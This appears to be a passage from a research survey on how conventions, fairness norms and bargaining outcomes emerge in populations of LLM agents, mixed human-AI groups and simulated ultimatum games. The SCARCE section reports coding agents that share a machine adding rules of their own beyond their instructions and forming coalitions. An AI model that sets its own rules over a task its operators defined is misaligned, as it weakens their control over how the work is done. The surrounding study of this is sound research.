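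The reply answers the second objection fairly well. The later study by Flint and colleagues largely answers the first, because its agents kept their last five interactions, successful or not, and populations still usually reached consensus. But neither point rules out the simpler explanation that copies of the same model agree because they prefer the same name from the start.

In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, which also includes an ultimatum game, 24 agents chose from ten names. Six of the twelve models he tested reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his test could detect one. He had full records for five of these six, and in all five, each of the first 20 interactions was a match on the first name in the list. With random pairing, about 20 of the 24 agents would have made their first choice by then, before they had any past interactions to learn from.

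Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced unreadable answers with the first name. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a known result instead of negotiating. He then gave each agent the list in a different random order. The five models settled on the same names as before, but they now needed 75 to 129 interactions. The shared order had therefore hidden some adjustment between agents, though a common preference for particular names still seems to have decided the result.

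A simpler version of the game, in which agents start without shared preferences, took a median of 2,076 interactions to reach consensus. This suggests how much the shared preference sped up consensus, although the agents in the simpler version also follow a different rule.

Whether a convention formed could depend on the prompt. Presenting the agents' description as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Telling Llama 3.1 8B agents that they were self-interested raised the share from zero to 100%. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of how populations of that model will behave, and even weaker evidence about language models in general. All the models in these studies are also older or smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

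A useful check is to compare each population with copies of the same model that never interact. If those copies already choose the same name, the population's agreement is not evidence that interaction produced a convention. GPT-4o's choice between *White* and *African* passes this check, because the model initially favored neither name and a preference appeared only after agents had interacted.

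Even then, the result may not be arbitrary in the way that driving on the left or right is. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a shared behaviour counts as a norm only if different groups in similar conditions can settle on different versions of it. By this standard, GPT-4o's word is a norm in a group of ten, which can settle on either word, but not in a population of 1,000, which always settles on *African*. The paper also points out that the experimenters supplied the reward for matching. The naming game shows that LLM agents can coordinate when rewarded for it, but not which conventions they would form without a reward.

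## Language-model agents that divide money or resources

LLM agents may divide money fairly from their first game. Their training text describes many fair divisions, including the results of well-known bargaining experiments, and developers train them further to be helpful and agreeable. An equal split among LLM agents is therefore weak evidence that they learned it from one another. Testing whether their behaviour changes when the payoffs change or a partner acts differently is more informative.

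### Offers and refusals in single games

Besides the naming game, Bin Tareaf had his twelve open-weight models play ultimatum games over 100 points, with each model playing as both proposer and responder. People in such experiments offer about 40 on average. Seven of the models offered between 47 and 51, three offered 20 to 22, and the other two offered 40 and 60. Each game was a single encounter, so the models' offers differed before they had any chance to learn from a partner.

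When a model always offers 50 to copies of itself, the copies never face a lower offer, so Bin Tareaf also presented each responder with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50, in twenty games each. In one version, responders received nothing if they refused, as usual. In the other, they received 40 for refusing, so they did best by refusing any offer below 40.

| Behaviour when refusing paid 40 | Models |
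|---|---|
| Refused offers up to 37 and accepted offers of 40 or more | 1 |
| Moved its threshold part of the way to the right level | 2 |
| Moved its threshold in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Kept the same threshold | 3 |
| Acquired a threshold, but at 30 | 1 |
| Had no clear threshold | 3 |

Only R1-Distill, the one model trained for step-by-step reasoning, responded correctly. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including offers of 10 when refusing would have paid 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the usual version, where refusing paid nothing.

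Qwen3-32B had no threshold for refusing offers in the usual version of the game. When refusing paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, even though both were less than 40. That cutoff is close to the level at which people tend to refuse, and Bin Tareaf interprets it as a memorised threshold.

Adaptive play assumes that agents usually make the best reply, so it is a poor guide to agents that ignore the payoff from refusing. But the models tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and the result for reasoning comes from only one model. The strongest models of late 2026 may respond to payoffs much more reliably.

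### Ten rounds with the same partner

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation platform called Light Society. LLM agents with profiles based on answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, played the ultimatum game to divide 100 units. In single games the mean offer was 41.0 units, about the same as among people.

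When 300 pairs played ten rounds each, the mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. Refusals rose to a peak of 19% in round seven, then fell to about 2% by the end. Proposers gained from this, since an accepted offer of 40 leaves the proposer with 60, while the averages for the last round imply that proposers kept about 72.

The agents' offers moved away from the equal split. Proposers may have adapted by testing lower offers until responders stopped resisting. Alternatively, the models may have reproduced a familiar pattern, since Guan and colleagues report a similar one in repeated experiments with people. A comparison with responders who refused every low offer would have helped to separate the two explanations. The design also kept the pairs separate, so no custom could spread through a population, and ten rounds are too few to show where offers would settle.

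LLM agents can start out behaving as people do but adapt differently. Bin Tareaf also ran a public-goods game, in which four agents repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a shared pool. Eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the tenth. People usually contribute less over time, whereas seven of the models contributed more and three ended by contributing exactly what they had at first.

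### People, language models and Bayesian traders

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new trading game, so a model is less likely to be able to recall the usual result. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values, between 10 cents and a dollar, for the other colours. The game lasts nine turns, and on each turn one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another.

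The researchers compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that update their beliefs about the other players' values after each response and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Each group contained only one kind of player. The table shows results across versions with two, three and four colours.

| Players | Share of the possible gains achieved | Typical offer |
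|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Fewer chips than they ask for |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People offer about one chip for one; GPT-4o often offers more than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often more chips than it asks for |

With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the possible gains and people 59%, but their offers differed. People's offers looked balanced, although trading equal numbers of chips need not produce equal gains. For example, suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players, while a blue chip is worth 45 cents to one and 95 cents to the other. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green chip, the first gains 5 cents and the second gains 45. The language models often made offers that would have left them worse off, sometimes offering up to five chips for one.

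This looks more like a tendency to concede than a preference for equality. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations could cause it, but they did not test this. They also did not measure whether the language models changed their offers after refusals, so the study provides more evidence about the models' starting tendencies than about learning.

A tendency to concede could still affect which convention prevails. People in the Hong Kong contract-game experiment mostly erred by asking for more. If LLM agents instead err mostly by asking for too little, the theory of intentional errors would not describe them, and their errors in a contract game could favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky or logit solution.

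### Mutual concessions in repeated games

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied Gemini agents that could respond to each other over about ten rounds. In one game, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and the first earns

x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

If each firm makes the best reply to the other, both choose a quantity of 5 and earn 25. If both chose 3.75, each would earn about 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 for one round by raising its quantity to 5.625.

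Both agents started with a quantity of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75. The other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75. When the researchers made one agent's partner raise its quantity to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the partner cut back to 2.5. In another run, an agent abandoned cooperation towards the end, choosing 4.5 in round nine and 5.25 in the last round.

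The agents were clearly responding to each other, but the prompts probably encouraged them to. In a related game, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. The researchers told the agents that everyone would gain if they all lowered their bids, and that they should match low bids and punish exploitation. When the prompt mentioned several rounds but gave no such advice, agents changed their choices slowly and the outcome depended on where they started. When it told them to consider only the current round, they reached the ordinary equilibrium.

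Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that fairness was central. They describe each agent as maximising

own payoff + θ × others' payoffs − (γ/2) × squared differences between choices,

where θ is the weight on other agents' payoffs and γ the weight on acting alike. They let both weights change every round, so the formula could fit almost any sequence of choices. It describes the behaviour but does not test the explanation.

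Two other results are more informative, because they suggest that the agents were trying to match one another, at least while this did not lower their payoffs too much. The agents acted erratically when they could see only the total quantity, even though that was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. They still acted alike when their valuations differed slightly, but switched abruptly to best replies when the difference was large.

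### Fairness that training removes

Interaction can also change a model itself if developers train it on the results. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, did this with reinforcement learning. In one of their games, two agents divide ten coins in each round. One agent, chosen at random, values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their proposals.

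In a single round, asking for all ten coins is always the best choice. If both agents do this, each gets five coins, and their average payoff is (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5. If the agent with the higher value takes everything, the average is 50, and both agents benefit over many rounds as their positions change.

Agents trained only on their own rewards ended up asking for everything. The same kind of training produced greedy play in every model family tested, even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where all the models had started out more cooperative. A cooperative tendency from earlier training therefore may not survive further training. In the coin game, each agent got half of the coins because both had tried to take them all, so an equal split is not enough to establish fairness.

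A different training method, Advantage Alignment, produced more reciprocal behaviour. When an agent's recent results have been better than expected, the method reinforces actions that help its partner, and when they have been worse, it discourages those actions. Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 per round with one another. But Piche and colleagues report that two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so chance during training can still determine the outcome.

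In the Nash demand game, two agents who both ask for everything get nothing, so training on rewards should push at least one of them to ask for less. These results therefore do not mean that LLM agents would become greedy in that game, but this argument does not show whether they would reach the division that the theory predicts.

### Rules for a shared computer

Coding agents that share a computer also have to divide a resource, although that is not their main task. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, gave five agents separate programming projects but only one machine to run their code on. Each agent had 1,000 credits, 25 minutes per project and up to four projects in a row. Before using the machine, the agents stated their bids, could message each other privately, and voted on the order and length of their turns.

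The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding who went first, but some models added their own rules. The researchers used language models to classify the agents' behaviour in more than 1,500 records. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds in which each behaviour appeared.

| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
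| Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Letting the shortest job go first is a standard scheduling rule. Models that formed no lasting relationships used it too, so the models probably learned it in training. Other rules were more arbitrary, such as settling ties by task number, which one agent proposed and another later cited as the group's established rule. Some pairs agreed to take turns, and agents sometimes gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier promise.

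Among GLM-5.3 agents, reciprocity and coalitions disappeared when the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. This is partly inevitable, because an agent cannot return a favour it does not remember. But it shows that agents with memory were using their shared history and not just talking about favours out of habit.

Some of the agreements later gave way to bidding wars. A richer agent's advantage could also fade as its budget shrank. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 500 extra credits, it came first in 45% of the rounds it entered while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in only 11% after its budget fell below one-third.

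SCARCE provides the clearest evidence here of rules that depend on past interactions, but Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether these rules improved the overall use of the machine. They also did not test whether similar groups settle on different rules, which would show how much the rules depend on chance.

### Experimenters who supply the stakes

Anagnou and Salge argue that in other LLM experiments, as in the naming game, the experimenters supply the reward, so the results are weak evidence of what agents would care about without it. Prompts usually include the payoffs and often an instruction to maximise them, and models may recognise a textbook game from its description.

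Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal". The agent may also try to help the supplier's agent, and it has no score for balancing the two aims. A theory based on stated payoffs would then omit part of what determines the agreement. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing how agents behave under open-ended instructions like this one and under explicit payoffs.

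Experiments with people also assign payoffs, as Anagnou and Salge acknowledge, but researchers know much more about what people value outside the laboratory. Hypothetical points may be an especially poor guide to how models behave when something is at stake. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes that models give away far more than people do when the giver loses nothing, and that the amount depends on the prompt.

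Researchers could change a game's story and labels to make it harder for models to recognise, but this would not remove a general preference for equal shares. Recognition may also matter less than it seems, because when Bin Tareaf asked models to identify the games, their answers did not predict how they played.

Changing the payoffs is a stronger test because the familiar behaviour is no longer the best. In Bin Tareaf's altered prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gave a higher payoff than defecting. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. In the usual game, defecting in the last round makes sense because the partner can no longer retaliate, but here it only reduced the agent's payoff.

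New games and practical tasks, such as the trading game and SCARCE, also make recall less likely, although the researchers still set the chip values, budgets and deadlines. Both the game and SCARCE address the objection about textbook games better than the objection about stakes.

However, giving agents a goal does not always determine the result. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents repeatedly chose how much to give one another, and new agents learned from the more successful half. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. Runs of the same model also differed, which suggests that both training and early events mattered.

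### An equal split without selection

No one seems to have published a long run of the Nash demand game or the contract game in a population of LLM agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a demand game over 100 tokens among its tests of models from different companies. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), pairs of models divide a dollar over only five rounds. In one sample exchange, two models asked for 40 and 50 cents, then raised their demands to 45 and 75, which together exceeded the dollar.

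If a population of language-model agents settled on equal shares, that would not necessarily support stochastic stability theory. Copies of a model that always asks for half would produce the predicted division immediately, even if they had never interacted before, with no learning and no errors to dislodge other conventions.

A weaker preference for equality could have a similar effect by changing which errors agents make. In the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70, suppose each agent sees ten past demands. Under an unequal convention, the disadvantaged side mistakenly asks for 50 in 10% of its choices. Under the equal split, agents mistakenly ask for 70 in only 0.1%. A favoured agent would then see enough errors to lower its demand in about 7% of samples, while an agent at the equal split would do so in about one in five billion. In the earlier calculation, where both error rates were 5%,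 the first probability was only about 11 times the second.

An asymmetric demand game could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose sides A and B divide 100 tokens and can each ask for 30, 50 or 70. An A-agent gets one point per token, while a B-agent gets 4√y points for y tokens. Each agent knows only its own payoffs and sees 20 past demands by the other side. The table shows the fewest errors needed to leave each convention.

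| Tokens for A and B | Points for A and B | Errors needed to leave | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 70 | 30 and 33 | 4 | A preference for equal points |
| 50 and 50 | 50 and 28 | 5 | A preference for equal tokens |
| 70 and 30 | 70 and 22 | 6 | Adaptive play with uniform errors |

The long-run prediction under adaptive play is 70–30, which is also the Nash solution on this menu. As in the earlier example with square-root valuations, B-agents concede sooner at the equal split. The factor of 4 does not affect their best replies, but it means that a preference for equal points would move the division in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Agents could act on that preference only if they knew both sides' payoffs, so an experimenter could reveal these in a second set of runs and see whether the division changed.

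The experiment should be practical because it has few cases to test. If the order of past demands does not matter, 20 demands can form only 231 combinations, or 462 for both sides together. An experimenter could record how often a model chooses each demand in each case, as Flint and colleagues did for names, and then simulate millions of rounds from each starting convention. The model would have to answer each prompt many times because the long-run result depends on rare choices.

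Some of the answer would be visible before the simulation began. A B-agent that sees twenty demands for 70 can earn something only by asking for 30, so if it still asks for 50, its preference for equality outweighs its experience. If it asks for 30 but the simulated population still spends most of its time at 50–50, the model's errors probably lean towards equal shares. The experimenter should also vary how much the two sides' payoffs differ, because the agents studied by Yao and colleagues abruptly stopped matching each other once their valuations were far enough apart.

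## Populations that mix models, people and fixed agents

Most of the language-model populations described so far consist of copies of one model. Practical systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones, or put AI agents alongside people. Members of a mixed population can respond differently to the same history, so the convention may depend on who the members are as well as on payoffs and chance.

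### Which model's label wins

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, in a naming game with 24 agents, eight of each model. At the start, all 20 places in each agent's memory held the same meaningless five-letter label, which was different for each model. In each interaction, one random agent chose a label and another replaced the oldest entry in its memory with that label.

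Most of the earlier naming games rewarded agents for matching, but this one did not. The agents also did not know which model a label came from, so unlike the labelled groups, they could not keep separate customs for different kinds of partner.

In each of the seven families tested, with 108 trials per family, the strongest model's label won most often, then the middle model's, then the weakest's. The largest Gemma 4 model's label won 78% of its trials. The outcome still depended partly on chance, since the smallest model's label won 7% to 9% of trials in each of the three families with downloadable weights.

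The advantage largely disappeared among three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, against 33% expected by chance. The first two won about equally often even though they score 85% and 69% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Influence in this game may depend more on size, or on something correlated with it, than on general ability.

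Minegishi and colleagues trace the advantage to how strongly a model favours the most common label in its memory. They measure this with an assertion strength, w. If one of two labels fills a share m of an agent's memory, the agent chooses that label with probability

m + w·m(1 − m)(2m − 1).

When w is zero, the agent chooses each label as often as it appears in memory. If one label fills 60% of the memory, the smallest Gemma model (w = 2.52) chooses it 72% of the time, and the largest (w = 3.44) chooses it 77% of the time. An agent making the best reply in a game that rewards matching would always choose it, so the larger model behaves more like the agents in Young's theory.

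The researchers suspect that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their prompts, but they did not test this directly. A longer memory also helped the large model. Its share of wins in the Gemma population rose from 42% with a memory of six to 83% with a memory of 20, probably because a longer memory averages out more of the randomness in individual choices.

### How common a label must be to grow

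Minegishi and colleagues describe the whole population with the replicator equation, a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²).

Here xₖ is the share of all choices that go to label k, wₖ is the strength of the model that started with that label, and the sum covers all labels. One unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. A label spreads when its weighted share, wₖxₖ, is above the population's average.

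With only two labels, let x be the share of the stronger model's label. The equation becomes

dx/dτ = x(1 − x)[w₁x − w₂(1 − x)],

so this label grows once

x > w₂/(w₁ + w₂).

For the largest and smallest Gemma models, the tipping share is 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 42%. The stronger model's label could therefore start in the minority and still take over. If both models had the same strength, the tipping share would be 50%.

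The strengths come from runs with three labels, so the 42% is an extrapolation. Minegishi and colleagues also ran populations with two labels, but always with 12 agents of each model. That 50% starting share is above the tipping share for every pair, so these runs cannot show where the tipping share lies.

The two-label runs allow a weaker check of the formula, which gives tipping shares of 42% for the Gemma pair, 39% for a Qwen 2.5 pair and 35% for a Qwen 3.5 pair. The larger Qwen 3.5 model should therefore have had the biggest advantage. With a memory of 20, however, it won 85% of trials, the same as the larger Qwen 2.5 model, while the larger Gemma model won 90%. These results do not support the predicted order, but each figure comes from 48 trials, so chance could explain the differences.

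The equation also assumes that a label spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. In practice, once a small model's label becomes common, the large model's agents repeat it too. If each agent instead applies its own strength to whatever is in its memory, a rough calculation gives a tipping share of about 46% for the Gemma pair. In a population of 24, the two estimates differ by about one agent. An experimenter could look for the tipping point by starting populations of that size with 8 to 12 agents of the larger model.

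The choice between these two versions matters more in the long run. In the original equation, the other label must reach 58% to displace the large model's label but only 42% to displace the small model's, so the large model's label should also last longer. But if every agent strengthens whichever label is common in its memory, both conventions are equally hard to displace, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. Their trials ended at consensus and so could not show how long a convention lasts. A stronger model may often determine the first convention without affecting how long it lasts.

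A single measure of bargaining strength for each model may not be enough to predict which model gets more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied models from different developers negotiating in a supply chain, where each side had private information. The division of the gains shifted by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which developers' models faced each other, and the paper concludes that bargaining power is a property of the pairing rather than of either model. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark, and the delay cost them between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

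### People and language models

Agents of different kinds can also fail to form a convention with each other, even when they have nothing to bargain over. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described one of ten figures and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Both saw whether the choice was right, and each figure came up once in every block of ten rounds.

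The first experiment used data from 109 students and OpenAI's GPT-5. The students did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Later accuracy | Length of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% in block five | Fell from 20 words to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% by block four | Fell from 58 words to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% in block five | About 30 words in block five |

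The two copies of GPT-5 learned from the earlier rounds. They started no better than the mixed pairs, so they did not simply share a good set of descriptions already. The mixed pairs also improved, but much less.

When describing figures, people mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described shapes and their positions. Both usually reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person, success made no significant difference to how much it reused.

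In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them as the game went on. Its exchanges with people became as brief as those between human pairs, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. The researchers suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways, as well as be willing to repeat what worked.

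Both partners in each GPT-5 pair used the same model and prompt, so their success does not show that two different language models could form a convention. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with a similar study by Zeng and others, in which one partner gave all the descriptions and AI pairs became less accurate over time.

The experiment may provide little evidence about the Nash demand game, because a demand for 50 out of 100 is hard to misunderstand. Misunderstanding is more likely when agents have to agree on what counts as a normal rate or an equal contribution.

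### Agents trained on different standards of fairness

Agents can also understand each other perfectly but disagree about which division is right. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in agents that different developers might train separately and then use in the same environment. One of their games is a contract game that two agents play repeatedly, with two contracts called B and S.

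| | Second agent names B | Second agent names S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent names B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent names S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three reasonable standards favor three different outcomes. Contract B gives the larger total, and contract S gives equal payoffs. The Nash product is 4 for both contracts, but it would rise to 4.5 if the agents could choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, since their average payoffs would then be 3 and 1.5.

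The researchers trained some agents to follow a stated standard and punish a partner who departed from it. The standard was either the largest total payoff or the largest total after a penalty for inequality. Other agents used the learning method LOLA, which accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner's learning but does not specify a standard of fairness.

Agents usually cooperated even with partners from other training runs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game on a grid, both of which had one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several ways to cooperate, performance fell slightly when agents from different runs had the same standard, and sharply when their standards differed. LOLA agents also failed with partners from other runs of the same algorithm, because pairs in different runs had settled on different contracts.

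Stastny and colleagues proposed giving an agent several acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following another standard in the set, the agent chooses again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of its standards would justify.

They tested this in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. The players must collect some coins together, which benefits one player more than the other. Each can collect other coins alone. The table shows how well agents from separate training runs did. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two standards.

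| First agent's standard | Second: largest total | Second: inequality penalty | Second: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One pairing of agents with conflicting standards had the worst score, 0.12. Replacing either agent with a flexible one raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which was replaced. The reverse pairing scored 0.92 with no flexible agent, so conflicting standards did not always prevent cooperation. One probable reason is that the two players have different positions in the game. If the player who gains less from shared coins takes some coins alone to reduce the inequality, a partner who cares only about the total may treat this as cheating and punish it.

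Flexible agents are at a disadvantage because they end up following the standards of rigid partners. Stastny and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. In the two-contract game, suppose accepting B is a best response to the first agent and accepting S is a best response to the second. When these two agents meet, the first can earn at most 2, its payoff from accepting S, and the second can earn at most 1, its payoff from accepting B. An agent can earn more only if its partner is willing to give way, and others can exploit such a partner.

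Developers therefore face a bargaining problem of their own when they decide whether to make their agents flexible. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either contract, and how long they take does not matter, the average payoffs are as follows.

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

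Each developer does best with a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. There are again two conventions, which differ in which developer has the rigid agent. If many developers on each side learned by adaptive play with uniform errors, errors by one-third of one side would be enough to overturn either convention, so the theory would not favour either one.

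### Later evidence on conflicting standards

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this remedy since 2021, although several later experiments are relevant to the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested language models in games where both players want to match but prefer different options. Without communication, the models chose the same option only 47% of the time, no better than if they had tossed coins.

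In *Sharing the Road* (2026), LLM agents with either fair or aggressive objectives bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. When only one side had a fair objective, the effect depended on which side it was, as in the coin game. Information about traffic also changed how a fair agent interpreted its task. In some cases, it took fairness to mean meeting different safety needs instead of simply giving up space. Agents given the same instruction to be fair may therefore still apply different standards.

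Stastny and colleagues also suggested that agents might discuss which principles to use. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) used groups of AI agents to repeat an experiment in which groups of people discuss principles for distributing income. The results are somewhat encouraging, as the same principle won in 29 of 33 AI groups and 23 of 34 human groups, and the AI groups reached agreement more often. But the English- and Mandarin-speaking agents had similar preferences before the discussion, so this was an easier task than reconciling agents trained on conflicting standards.

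Group size can also matter when members of a population want different things. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), groups of learning agents preferred different colours of berry and could replant bushes in the colour they wanted. When competing groups were the same size, the population made little progress towards any group's goal. Replanting became common only once the largest group passed a certain size.

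### Fixed AI agents in an ultimatum game

People can also add rigid agents to a population to try to change its custom. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) modelled the ultimatum game with 100 simulated human proposers and 100 simulated human receivers, and added AI agents that never change their behaviour. These agents are similar to the committed minorities in the naming game.

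Proposers divide a total of 1 and offer either 0.5 or 0.1. Each receiver refuses any offer below a threshold of either 0.5 or 0.1. Nobody switches roles, so Young's argument that switching roles leads to an equal division does not apply.

From time to time, one person compares their average payoff with that of another agent in the same role, who may be a person or an AI agent. If the first earns πₐ and the second π_b, the first copies the second with probability

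1/(1 + exp[−β(π_b − πₐ)]).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. When β is 0.1, payoffs hardly matter, and a person copies the other in about half of comparisons. When β is 100, a person copies someone who earns 0.1 less only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A person also occasionally switches to the other behaviour at random.

Song and colleagues assume that these random switches are so rare that each new behaviour either spreads to everyone in that role or disappears before the next one arises. The human population is then nearly always in one of four states.

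| State | Human offers | Human thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generous | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Deadlocked | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unfair | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability of moving from one state to another is given by the chance that a single new behaviour spreads. These probabilities determine the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. The method is similar to stochastic stability analysis, but the agents copy one another instead of making best replies. Without AI agents, the population spends nearly all its time in the unfair state when β is 1 or more.

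AI proposers who always offer 0.5 do little to change this. Receivers with a low threshold get those offers too, and they also accept offers of 0.1 from other proposers, so a high threshold never earns a receiver more. Generous AI proposers also don't make low offers less profitable for human proposers. They can influence people only if people copy them, and under strong selection nobody copies an agent who earns less.

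AI receivers with a threshold of 0.5 refuse low offers, which reduces what human proposers earn by making them. They also give human receivers a high threshold to copy. Once everyone offers 0.5, high and low thresholds earn the same, so human receivers' thresholds can drift either way. Fixed AI receivers make this drift one-sided, toward 0.5, because people can copy their threshold, which never changes.

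With a single AI receiver, a new high threshold has about a 19% chance of spreading through a population in the generous state, while a new low threshold has about a 0.2% chance of spreading through one in the fair state. Under weak selection, one AI receiver is therefore enough to keep the simulated population in the fair state nearly all the time.

### How many strict receivers are enough

For strong selection, with β = 100, Song and colleagues report that about 58 AI receivers are needed. Their published equations imply a higher number. When all human receivers accept low offers and M AI receivers refuse them, a proposer earns 0.5 from a fair offer and

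0.9 × 100/(100 + M)

on average from a low one. With 58 AI receivers, the low offer still earns 0.57. The two offers earn the same only when there are 80 AI receivers.

The long-run prediction can change before that point, because the AI receivers also make the fair state harder to leave. In a calculation with the published equations, it changes at about 76 AI receivers. But a population that starts in the unfair state would still take far too long to reach the fair one, because a new fair offer has about one chance in 10⁴⁹ of spreading to all human proposers, compared with one in 100 when there are 80 AI receivers. Under strong selection, reaching the fair state in any realistic period therefore takes about 80 AI receivers.

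The reported figure may come from a limit of computer arithmetic. The calculation of the chance that the population leaves the unfair state uses a number of about 10³¹⁵ with 57 AI receivers and about 10²⁹⁹ with 58. Standard software cannot store numbers above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, so it would treat that chance as exactly zero with 57 receivers but not with 58.

The same doubt applies to the finding that AI proposers can replace some of the AI receivers, as long as there are 58 AI agents in total. One of the combinations reported to work has 20 AI receivers and 38 generous AI proposers, but a low offer would still earn 0.75 in that population.

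Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers who offer 0.5 only to receivers with a high threshold and 0.1 to everyone else. Unlike unconditionally generous proposers, these reward receivers for having a high threshold. Song and colleagues report that about eight are needed at β = 100. The equations suggest about 13 for the long-run prediction, and more than 25 for a high threshold to earn more than a low one in a population that starts in the unfair state. Selective proposers are still more effective than strict receivers, but the model assumes that they know each receiver's threshold in advance.

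### AI agents that adapt

A strict AI receiver loses money while low offers are common, so a short-sighted learner would stop refusing them. Patient Q-learners sometimes held out for fair offers in the experiments described earlier, but each faced one partner whose offers it could influence. A single receiver among more than a hundred would rarely gain enough from holding out to make up for the money it lost.

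Operators would therefore have to keep their agents strict despite the lost payoffs. With 80 AI receivers and 100 people who accept low offers, 44% of low offers are rejected until proposers change their behaviour. Each time, the AI agent loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9. Song and colleagues acknowledge that such losses could offset some of the benefit, and suggest studying agents that learn.

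*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) models AI agents that use Q-learning alongside simulated people, who judge outcomes as gains or losses and also learn as they play. Having these learners play the ultimatum game would show whether the simulated people learn from AI receivers to make fair offers before the AI receivers learn from them to accept low ones.

### Whether people copy AI agents

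The strong effect of a single AI receiver depends on people copying it. If people copied only other people, one AI receiver would change proposers' average payoffs by about 1% and have almost no effect.

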